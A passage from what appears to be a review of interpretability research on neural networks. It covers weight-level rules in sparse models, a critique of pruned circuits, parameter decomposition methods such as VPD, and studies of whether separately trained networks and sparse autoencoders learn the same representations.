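| sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| ordinary, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| ordinary, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

All the percentages are for non-zero weights. The abstract says 12 to 31 per cent of a sparse model's weights have a single short description, but the paper doesn't derive this range. Both ends of the range fall between the results for one new text and for ten, so it may come from a test of intermediate strictness. The figures of 15.0 and 9.6 per cent are safer because the paper explains their derivation.

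Even in the sparse models, about 85 and 90 per cent of the non-zero weights fail. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also conclude that the great majority of all the parameters in these models have an explanation, but they count the weights that are zero. If 99 per cent of a model's weights are zero and 15 per cent of the rest pass, the total is 99.15 per cent, and 99 points of that come from weights that do nothing.

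The contrast between sparse and ordinary models is more convincing than any single percentage. It held whichever of four language models wrote the rules, although the rates differed by up to 30 points. Noise may explain part of the contrast, because the ordinary models had very few weights with large effects, and a rule can fail if its weight's effect is too small to measure. But the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size, and about a quarter of their high-impact weights passed.

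Many of the rules are simple. One weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from". A unit that responds to numbers has nine non-zero incoming weights, including some with rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. In the story model, some of one unit's incoming weights respond to words such as "whispered" and "said", others suppress the unit after "thought" and "believed", and several respond to commas and full stops. The unit seems at first to detect verbs of speaking, and someone looking only at its activation would miss these separate contributions.

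A rule describes when a weight matters, but not what the weight then does. The rules are also short Python functions, which can check nearby words but can't easily express "this refers to a person". For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. With access to the previous eight tokens, the best rule scored 0.83. Some of the weights that failed may therefore have a clear purpose that these rules can't describe.

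### Circuits that the full network does not use

Drori repeated Gao's experiment and also checked whether the small circuits matched what the unpruned models were doing. Earlier researchers had found that switching off the right parts of an image network with *random* weights could make it perform well, so a search for small circuits might build a mechanism that the original network never used.

Drori first tested pruning on a nonsense task. In the normal version, the model read a phrase such as "when Rita went out," and had to continue with "she", or with "he" after a male name. In the nonsense version, the right answer was "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. A model would have no reason to learn this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The normal task needed about 10 nodes, so the real mechanism was at least easier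 to find. But a network with 10,000 nodes has about 10⁸⁸ possible sets of 30, so some may solve a task by chance.

Some circuits also left out essential steps. In the intact model, one attention head attended from the end of the phrase back to the name. The pruned circuit had no queries or keys, so the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes were active almost only on names. Someone who read this circuit would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need to find the name.

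Pruning also changed what individual nodes did. One node's activation was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the original. Another distinguished questions from statements after pruning, but in the original model its activation at the end of a sentence did not depend on whether the sentence was a question. In such cases, a clear label for a node in the pruned circuit would be wrong for the same node in the full network.

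The last test checked how pruned circuits handle kinds of input that were not used in pruning. The model had to continue sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun for the first name, here "him". Drori pruned using only pairs of names of opposite gender. On these pairs, two rules give the right answer: match the gender of the first name, or choose the opposite gender to the second. The rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 89 per cent of opposite-gender prompts and 81 per cent of same-gender ones, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 produced a circuit that was accurate enough on the original opposite-gender task, but many of these circuits followed the second rule and gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

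A normalisation layer may be partly responsible. It scales activations to a standard size, so when pruning removes most of them, the layer enlarges the rest. A few nodes that each contribute a little to the right answer can then appear to be enough. When Drori held the scale at its value in the intact model, the circuits became much larger. They performed better on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but, surprisingly, worse in the smaller one. *Sparse but Not Simpler* limits this enlargement in its own circuits and reports that, without the limit, pruned networks could wrongly appear to have simpler circuits than intact ones.

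These problems may affect some of the original results more than others. Drori set unwanted nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, while Gao's team held them at their average activation. Drori later thought that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes just to choose between "he" and "she". Gao's bracket circuit correctly predicted mistakes by the full network, which is evidence that doesn't depend on pruning, but there is no such evidence for the average circuit size across 20 tasks.

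Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which a researcher replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's activation with its value on some other input. Using an average instead removes this variation, which makes the test easier to pass. Drori thinks his results show a flaw in the pruning method and provide little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. The problem affects the tests of single weights less, because they remove one weight at a time and leave the rest of the network in place.

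As a remedy, a researcher who works on splitting weights into components suggested removing randomly chosen parts of the network outside the circuit, instead of always removing everything outside it. Suppose three nodes add 2, 3 and −3 to the score for the right answer, for a total of 2. Removing the second and third together leaves the total unchanged, so the first node looks like the whole circuit. Random removal would sometimes remove only the second, which changes the total to −1 and shows that the first node isn't the whole circuit.

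An adversary could go further and search for the combination of removals that does the most damage. Researchers also use this idea when training a decomposition of the weights. The search needs some restrictions, because an adversary that can choose a different combination for every input could exploit random noise and break even a faithful circuit. Drori would like researchers to change the pruning method so that its circuits pass a test of faithfulness, then check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than ordinary ones.

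## Can the weights of an ordinary network be divided into understandable parts?

A network trained to have few connections is easier to understand, but training it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as training an ordinary one, so the networks people most want to understand will probably still be ordinary ones. Parameter decomposition works on an ordinary network after training. It looks for simple parts that add up to the network's weights, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them to process any one input.

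### Parts that add up to the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, call the parts subcomponents. Each belongs to a single weight matrix and has rank one, which means that it reads one direction in the incoming activations and writes one direction in the output. If V is the read direction and U the write direction, the subcomponent measures how far the activations point along V and outputs that number times U. The whole matrix is

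W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + … + Δ

where each UVᵀ is a table of weights that carries out one such operation, and Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out.

The weights into the two units of the lamp network are a sum of three subcomponents, one per lamp. The green subcomponent multiplies the green lamp's value by −0.50 and 0.87 and adds the results to the two units of network A. In network B, the multipliers are −0.97 and 0.26. Rotating the axes changes these numbers but not the division into colours, which is an advantage over deleting small weights. When only the red lamp is lit, the green and blue subcomponents contribute zero, so removing them changes nothing. The weight matrix has rank two, so a standard factorisation such as the singular value decomposition would give at most two parts and could not separate the three colours.

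Any matrix is a sum of rank-one parts in endlessly many ways, and most of those sums are useless. Bushnaq and colleagues have four aims for a good one:

- Parameter-faithful: the parts add up to the original weights.
- Minimal: as few parts as possible matter for the output on any one input.
- Mechanistically faithful: the parts that matter are enough to produce the output, whichever of the other parts are also present.
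- Simple: each part contains as little computational machinery as possible. Otherwise one could call the whole network a single part and stop there.

None of these aims refers to human concepts, so it would be a real finding if people could understand the parts. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the intuition behind the second and third aims. A model's weights may encode that Paris is the capital of France, but it should be possible to remove that knowledge without harm when the prompt is about the colour of the sky.

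### Which parts does an input need?

The method has gone through three versions. The first, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD, 2025), made every part a complete set of weights for the network, so a thousand parts took a thousand times the memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from the same year, switched to rank-one parts and tested them by removing random amounts of those that seemed unnecessary. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares this to pulling blocks from a Jenga tower without making it fall. In small artificial networks where researchers already knew the right parts, SPD recovered them. In language models, however, random removal missed some harmful combinations, and a deliberate search could find removals that made the model perform worse than random guessing. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) therefore makes that search part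 of training.

Both SPD and VPD train an auxiliary network alongside the subcomponents. For each subcomponent at each token, it estimates a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1. An importance of 1 means that removing the subcomponent would change the output, and 0 means that anyone can remove all or part of it without effect. During training, each subcomponent is present at a strength of

m = g + (1 − g) · r

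where *r* can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0.3 can have any strength from 0.3 to 1, and one with an importance of 0 can have any strength at all. The output should stay the same for every combination of values of *r*.

This is much stricter than removing all the unimportant parts at once and checking the result. Bushnaq and colleagues show why the stricter test is needed by describing an obviously worthless decomposition that passes the weaker one. For each text in the training data, it has a part whose weights are made up to give the network's exact output on that text, and that part is labeled important only for that text. One more part, never labeled important, makes the total equal the original weights. Each training text then needs just one part, and the output is perfect when only that part is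 present. But the decomposition is a giant lookup table that someone could build without looking inside the network.

The lookup table fails the stricter test, in which any combination of the unimportant parts can be removed. The made-up weights for one text were not chosen to work alongside those for another, so leaving both in place ruins the output. If a decomposition passes the test, the parts that explain the output on one text can be combined with the parts that explain it on another, and the resulting network should still work on both texts. Explanations of single predictions could then add up to an explanation of the whole network.

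Nobody can check every combination, so VPD uses two kinds of sample. It draws some values of *r* at random, and it gets others from an adversary, a procedure that adjusts the values step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. An unrestricted adversary would be too strict a test, because it could combine harmless noise into a large error. Suppose 10,000 inactive parts each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to some score. Together they usually change the score by about 1, but removing every negative one would change it by about 50. In tests, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same values for a whole batch of texts, so that it can only exploit flaws that affect many of them. In training they use a scheme that needs less compute, which carries the adversary's values over from one batch to the next.

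### Five terms in one loss

VPD adjusts the subcomponents and the auxiliary network together to reduce a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output when the adversary sets *r* | mechanistically faithful |
| stochastic reconstruction | the same divergence when *r* is random | mechanistically faithful |
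| importance minimality | the total of *g^p* over all subcomponents and tokens | minimal |
| frequency minimality | subcomponents that matter on many tokens | simple |
| Δ penalty | the squared size of whatever the subcomponents leave out | parameter-faithful |

The exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At 0.4, an importance of 0.1 adds about 40% as much to the penalty as an importance of 1, so the penalty approximates the number of subcomponents that matter.

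The frequency term deals with a weakness of rank as a measure of simplicity. Suppose two unrelated circuits read different directions, V_A and V_B, but write the same direction U. Their sum is U(V_A + V_B)ᵀ, which also has rank one, so VPD could store both circuits as a single subcomponent. The importance penalty gives no reason to separate them, because at least one of the two is needed whenever the combined one is. VPD therefore adds a penalty which, apart from a constant factor, is

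Σ s · log₂(1 + s)

where *s* is the total of a subcomponent's *g^p* over a batch of tokens. If the combined subcomponent matters on eight tokens, it costs 8 × log₂ 9, or 25.4. Two separate ones that matter on four tokens each cost 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or 18.6. Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula mostly by trial and error. They also offer a justification in terms of description length: errors in a frequently used part do more damage in total, so its weights have to be stated more precisely.

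### A small language model in 9,972 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of those weights, and left out the tables that convert tokens to and from activations. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 ended up in use. On average, 205 of these (2.1 per cent) had an importance above zero at each token.

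The next table gives the model's loss with different subcomponents present and Δ removed. "Compute recovered" is the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents present | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| all, at random permitted strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
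| only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| all, at strengths equal to their importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The two columns give very different impressions because the last stages of training take a lot of computation for a tiny improvement. With only the subcomponents that supposedly matter, the model is about as good as it was an eighth of the way through training. Putting back random amounts of the others lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.84, so the "unimportant" subcomponents together contribute something. These results still compare well with the only other figure Bushnaq and colleagues know of, 10 per cent for a sparse autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4, though comparisons between such different models are rough.

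The adversarial search finds larger differences from the original output. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, setting all 24 matrices to zero gives about 67. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore severely disrupt the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, for the reason given above, but they expect much more is achievable. They don't yet know how much is necessary for explanations of single predictions to be combined.

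The decomposition is also not a shorter description of the model as a whole. Each subcomponent contains 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix, so the 9,972 in use contain between 15 and 38 million, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. Only the description of a single step is short, because the 205 subcomponents in use at a typical token contain 1 to 3 per cent as many numbers as the matrices. An auxiliary network chooses those 205, using the whole passage, including later tokens. Based on its published dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model. If training computation is proportional to weights times tokens, as is usually assumed, training this network alone took about twice as much computation as training the language model.

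### What do the parts respond to?

Many of the subcomponents have an obvious theme. In the second layer's attention, one responds to "it", one to "and", "or", "but" and "&", and another mainly to words about time, such as "December" and "2002". Others are vaguer, with labels from a language model such as "fires universally on most tokens" and "heterogeneous subcomponent / lack of clear pattern".

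To measure this, Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several passages in which a subcomponent mattered and one in which it did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. When they ignored importances below 0.1, the subcomponents scored about as well as the features of transcoders trained to imitate each layer separately, and better than those of transcoders trained to reproduce the original model's final output. The comparison did not include a control with random weights, a test on which sparse autoencoders did badly, so it is unclear how much of the score reflects what the original model learned.

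The method adds most in attention layers, since transcoders only replace MLP layers. Its attention subcomponents usually spread over several heads. For example, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent in the second layer work together across several heads to make the model attend to recent tokens. They are important on 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens. Of the query subcomponents in that layer, only this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens when removed. A graph whose nodes are whole heads, like Wang's, would split this mechanism across several nodes.

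When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders with as many active parts, for each of three ways of counting the parts. But VPD had been trained on the model's final output and the transcoders on each layer's activations, and the advantage disappeared when both were trained on the output. However, output-trained transcoders that had learned with errors from earlier layers in their input did badly on clean input, and those that had learned on clean input did badly with the errors. In one case the loss rose by about 3 instead of 0.2, while VPD's rise stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 throughout. This suggests that the transcoders had partly learned to correct one another's mistakes, which the original network does not do.

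### Does the method find the same parts twice?

If a network has one true set of parts, running the method again from a different random start should find them again. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each part from one run with the most similar part from another and averaged the cosine similarities, where 1 means identical:

| Parts compared | Average best match |
|---|---|
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
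| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, groups of subcomponents | 0.32 |
| transcoders for single layers, trained on final output | 0.44 |
| transcoders for single layers, trained on activations | 0.81 |

Before training, the read and write directions scored 0.13 and whole subcomponents 0.01, so the agreement is well above chance, but it is still far from what a single set of parts would produce. (Whole subcomponents score lower because their similarity is the product of the similarities of the two directions.) Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, because there may be a range of equally faithful ways to divide the same network, and they care more about faithfulness than consistency. The result is still discouraging for the hope that weights contain *the* concepts a network has learned, since a subcomponent with a clear label may come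 from only one of several reasonable ways to divide the same weights.

The low agreement also weakens one argument for VPD, that it splits features less than transcoders do. Larger transcoders tend to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, and 57 per cent of the features in a small transcoder had more than one match in a transcoder eight times the size. The figure was only 2.7 per cent for two VPD runs, one with eight times as many available subcomponents as the other. But a match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, and if the average best match between runs is around 0.5, many subcomponents have no match at all and so could not be counted as split. The number of subcomponents in use is better evidence. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above) across four runs with very different numbers available, while the transcoders used nearly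 all their available features.

### "The princess lost her crown"

The model gives "her" a probability of 59 per cent after "The princess lost". To find out how it makes this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that keeps the prediction intact while an adversary controls the rest. The search left 150 subcomponents, which contain two main routes to the answer.

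1. On "princess", subcomponents in the first layer pick up that the word is female. In the last layer, attention carries this to the next token, "lost", as part of a general habit of attending to the previous token. There, an output subcomponent raises the score for "her". When the researchers removed that subcomponent from the intact model, its top prediction changed to "his".
2. On "lost", subcomponents in the third layer detect a verb and raise the scores of pronouns that could follow it.

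Both routes make sense to a human reader, though one subcomponent on the first route also responds to unrelated contexts, perhaps mainly scientific ones.

They then repeated the search without an adversary, switching off everything outside the chosen set. This gave a much tidier circuit of six subcomponents, nearly all on the same two routes. With only these six active, the probability of "her" was 90 per cent, higher than in the intact model. It fell below 0.05 per cent when an adversary could choose which of the other subcomponents to keep. The six are enough to produce "her", but they don't suppress other parts of the model that favour different words. Drori found a similar gap between pruned circuits and full networks using a different method.

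The circuit of 150 is more robust, but an adversary could still lower the probability from 59 to 44 per cent. Bushnaq and colleagues do not try to explain all 150 subcomponents. For "The prince lost", they found a set of 160, which included 95 of the subcomponents from the princess sentence at the same positions. The small circuit for "his" was less specific to one gender than the one for "her". When they ran the princess sentence with only the "his" circuit, the model predicted "his", which suggests that the model treats male pronouns as the default.

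### An edit by hand

Someone who understands a part should be able to predict what happens when they change it. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They replaced one subcomponent's write direction with a direction that favours the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

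The edit worked as intended, but ordinary fine-tuning worked better when given enough examples. The researchers compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small, low-rank change to the weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but the rest of the data more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. However, the researchers had used the subcomponent to select those examples, each centred on a token where it was important. Bushnaq and colleagues also chose emoticons because they had a few dedicated subcomponents, so the result doesn't show how often such edits would work.

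### Grouping the parts by description length

A subcomponent lies within a single matrix, but a mechanism may run through several. VPD therefore has an optional second step that groups subcomponents into larger components. It applies the minimum description length principle to the list of parts in use at each token and looks for the grouping with the lowest cost:

cost = Σ sᵢ · (log₂ k + α · rᵢ)

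Here *k* is the number of groups, *sᵢ* is the number of tokens on which at least one member of group *i* is important, and *rᵢ* is the group's total rank, in effect the number of subcomponents in it. Each time a group is in use, identifying it takes log₂ *k* bits. The other part of the formula, weighted by α, represents the description of the group's contents.

Suppose two subcomponents each matter on 100 tokens and coincide on 80 of them. Kept apart, they cost 200 × (log₂ *k* + α). As one group they are in use on 120 tokens and cost 120 × (log₂ *k* + 2α). Merging saves 80 indices but means describing an unneeded subcomponent 40 times, so it pays only if α is less than 2 log₂ *k*. With 10,000 groups, that is about 27. In general, for two equally common subcomponents, merging pays when

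α < c / (1 − c) × (log₂ k) / 2

where *c* is the probability that one matters given that the other does. If α is zero, merging any two subcomponents that ever coincide shortens the description. If α is very large, only subcomponents that nearly always occur together end up in the same group.

The procedure begins with every subcomponent on its own and merges pairs until only one group remains. At each step it picks at random from the merges that keep the description shortest, which helps it avoid getting stuck with a poor grouping. It then goes back to the point where merging stopped shortening the description. One of the resulting components includes subcomponents from attention in two layers, all of which matter mainly on opening angle brackets.

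Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used these groups and did not tune α carefully, because most subcomponents already made sense individually. The method groups only subcomponents that matter on the same token, so it can miss an attention mechanism that uses its query on one token and its key on another. In the comparison between runs, grouping raised the average match only from 0.28 to 0.32, so it did not reveal a more stable set of parts.

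### Which description should be short?

VPD is designed to shorten the list of weights that matter on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that this is the right goal. They want a short account of the computation, meaning everything the network does to turn an input into an output, and a short list of weights is only a proxy for that. The merged circuits above show that a short list doesn't guarantee a short account, since a single rank-one subcomponent can hide two unrelated mechanisms. The frequency penalty deals with that case, but there may be others nobody has noticed. Bushnaq and colleagues know of no general way to measure how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

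Their own circuits do not give such an account. The graph for "her" shows how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular sentence, but not the rule that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. Most of the missing rules are in the MLP layers, where many subcomponents feed the same units and each unit responds nonlinearly to their sum. If thousands of subcomponents interacted at every unit, understanding each one individually would not be enough. A preliminary measurement suggests that strong interactions occur mostly within groups or involve a few subcomponents that are nearly always in use, but the measure is crude and does not show how much the interactions affect the output.

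### Decomposing one skill at a time

VPD takes a lot of compute even for a tiny model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces the compute by decomposing only what a network uses on a chosen set of inputs. Christensen and Riggs had taken a simpler approach in 2025, running the method on the chosen inputs alone. But a few prompts produce activations in only a few directions, so the subcomponents are unconstrained in the other directions and can have unpredictable effects on other text.

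Targeted decomposition trains on both the chosen inputs and ordinary text. On the chosen inputs, the adversary can remove any amount of Δ, so the subcomponents must perform the computation without relying on it. On ordinary text, Δ is always present. The penalty on importance applies in both cases, which pushes anything used only on ordinary text into Δ and discourages the subcomponents from interfering there.

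Vigouroux and Sharkey first tried this on a small artificial network with 100 known mechanisms, one for each input feature. When they targeted three of the features, the method found exactly the three mechanisms that process them. They then decomposed the four-layer language model on just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Python programmers nearly always abbreviate these libraries to "np" and "pd", and the model completes the prompts that way. Two runs from different random starts matched each other much more closely than the full decompositions had, especially in their read directions. Decomposing both prompts together gave 77 subcomponents, of which 69 had a strong match in the decompositions of the single prompts. Of those 69, 18 matched subcomponents from the first prompt only, 19 from the second only, and 32 from both. This is encouraging, though two runs have far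 fewer ways to differ on two memorised phrases than on a whole model.

A broader test used CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages. The method found 1,638 subcomponents with about 7 per cent of the computation of the full decomposition, and its KL divergence under an adversary was 0.45 on CSS. A model built from only these subcomponents behaved much like the original on CSS (a divergence of about 0.6) but performed poorly on every other language tested, with a divergence of at least 2. In English it mostly repeated "the". Some subcomponents were surprisingly specific, such as one that matters on indentation in CSS but not in Python, so it must depend on something besides the spaces.

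The best evidence that such parts are real comes from a 12-layer model with 85 million weights, not counting its token tables. Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 subcomponents for the numpy and pandas prompts. When they removed the subcomponents specific to one prompt, the model no longer produced that prompt's completion, but its behaviour on other text barely changed. When they ran the decomposition without ordinary text, removing any subcomponent did widespread damage.

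They then chose two pairs of subcomponents, one in attention and one in an MLP, and swapped the write directions within each pair. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in the middle of real code. It still predicted "np" and "pd" as before in unrelated contexts. The training had not optimised for swaps, and they tried only these two pairs, so selection is unlikely to explain the result. But the test involved short memorised phrases, which are probably among the easiest things to isolate. Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that networks sometimes do the same job in several ways at once. A decomposition that needs only one of these ways may leave the others in Δ.

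### Sparse factors instead of sparse use

Sparse weight decomposition, the method of Yan and colleagues, also divides a matrix into rank-one parts, but each part connects to only a few units on either side and may matter on many inputs. As a result, the method needs no auxiliary network, and for a single matrix it needed less than 1 per cent of the data that transcoders and VPD used to reach a similar loss. The original form of VPD never got close enough to the intact model's loss for a fair comparison of circuits, so Yan and colleagues used a modified version that imitates the matrix's output.

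Replacing all of a network's matrices is harder than replacing one, because the errors accumulate. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, leaving about a third as many non-zero weights, the loss was 3.90. They then adjusted the non-zero values on 16 million tokens of text, which lowered the loss to 3.44. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of non-zero weights, reached 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens, about 180 times as many. However, the adjusted model is no longer GPT-2, so an explanation of its circuits might not be faithful to the original network.

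The method can also run on the weights alone, without any text. With three-quarters of the connections removed, this version stayed closer to the original matrix than the version that used text, with a relative error of 0.37 against 0.42, but it predicted text less well. It uses some of its limited connections on directions that activations rarely take, while the version with text concentrates on the directions they do take. Matching the original weights more closely therefore does not necessarily preserve more of what the network does.

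Counting connections also brings back the problem that results depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the axes of the lamp network doesn't change VPD's division into colours, but it changes how many non-zero numbers each part contains, and so which division a sparse method would select. Some of the parts still look meaningful. For a task that involves choosing a larger number, Yan and colleagues examined the two highest-ranked parts in each of three layers, and four of the six responded to numbers, quantities or measurements in unrelated text.

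## Do separately trained networks, and people, arrive at the same groupings?

Two runs of VPD on the same network produced components that only partly matched. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts agreement in harder cases, between separately trained networks and between networks and people. Networks can agree with one another without agreeing with people, as image classifiers would if they all relied on texture. Nearly all the evidence comes from activations, because networks of different sizes and designs have no matching weights to compare.

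### Measuring agreement

Comparing two networks unit by unit doesn't work, as lamp networks A and B show. Researchers instead give both networks the same inputs and compare how each network relates those inputs to one another. One common measure is centred kernel alignment:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the activations of the two networks, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted. A score of 1, as for networks A and B, means that the two networks have the same overall pattern of similarities, whichever way their axes point.

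A more local measure is the share of each input's *k* nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. If four of the ten pictures closest to a picture of a spaniel are the same in both networks, the score for that picture is 0.4. Two networks can score highly on this measure and still differ in their larger groupings. For example, both might place spaniels next to terriers, while one places dogs near wolves and the other places them near sofas.

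In 2024, Huh and colleagues used both kinds of measure to argue for the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, as networks become more capable, their activations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network processes pictures and the other processes text. To compare such a pair, researchers give one network a picture and the other its caption.

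### Does the convergence survive better controls?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can get higher scores without agreeing more. One reason is that CKA's chance value rises with width. For two sets of unrelated random numbers, CKA is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*), where *d* is the number of units and *n* the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, that gives 0.16 for networks 192 units wide and 0.89 for networks 8,192 units wide. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so width inflates their scores less. The neighbour measure hardly has this problem, because its chance value for *k* neighbours is *k*/(*n* − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours.

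Depth can also inflate similarity scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 24 and 32 layers give 768 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which caption went with which picture and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. If *s* is the real score and τ is the level that shuffled data exceed only 5 per cent of the time, the calibrated score is

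max( 0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ) )

Calibration turns a score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 into 0.20. Gröger and colleagues applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and calibrated CKA did not rise systematically as models grew. For the neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The networks' representations increasingly matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs were. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

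In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that calibrating the best match over all layers alone can remove the trend in CKA, so they regard global convergence as an open question. They also point out that the original hypothesis needs a much stronger criterion than agreement about neighbours.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis until its supporters specify what they are comparing and which differences they will ignore. If they ignore any difference that a linear map can remove, agreement is almost guaranteed. For example, with 1,024 inputs and 8,192 units, some linear map can usually turn one network's activations into any set of values. If they require identical distances, hardly any two networks will agree.

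High similarity may not come from learning, either. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. This is probably because random layers roughly preserve the similarities already present in their input, so two untrained networks given the same text start out similar, and training then makes them less similar. Trained networks may still learn some of the same structure, but a high score needs to be compared with an untrained control.

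### What do image models have in common?

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what networks converge to. Mahner, Lam and colleagues examined what image models agree on in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026). They showed 162 models 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and recorded the activations in each model's second-to-last layer. They summarised each model's table of similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more, so one might give high weights to photographs of food and another to photographs of red things.

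Next they measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. On a scale where 0 is chance, the scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on a single model gave a typical ceiling of 0.84. Untrained networks scored close to chance, so training produced the agreement here, unlike in the CKA comparison.

People then looked at the top photographs for 1,059 of the dimensions and said what, if anything, the photographs had in common. They could make no sense of 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions, but only 4 per cent of the most shared. Of the most shared, 80 per cent involved a kind of object or some other meaning, sometimes together with a similar appearance. Models with more shared dimensions also better predicted activity in the visual cortex of macaques and people's judgements of similarity. None of design, training data, size or accuracy explained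 which models had more shared dimensions.

This is unusually direct support for the idea that people can recognise what networks have in common. The choice of photographs may have contributed to the result, since people had picked them to illustrate everyday object categories. A more varied collection might reveal shared dimensions that nobody could name. The unshared dimensions contributed as much to each model's pattern of similarities as the shared ones did, so they are not just noise. A large part of what these models represent is therefore both particular to the model and hard for people to interpret.

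### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders the same way as VPD, by retraining them on the same network from a different random start. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) counted a feature as shared if two matching methods both paired it with the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 30 per cent of about 131,000 features were shared for Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent of about 33,000 for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

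Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest partner in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. Evidently, a feature can be easy to describe without belonging to a single set that every autoencoder would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives one useful way to divide up the activations, and that others may be equally good.

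Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found more agreement between runs. With a slightly looser rule for matching, 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Descriptions of the stable features more often involved phrases, grammar or broad meanings. The unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them did little harm, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

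The unstable features also covered nearly the same subspace in every run, though their individual directions differed. An artificial example shows how this can happen. Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. The autoencoders reliably recovered the other 80, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Lamp networks A and B likewise use different directions within the same plane.

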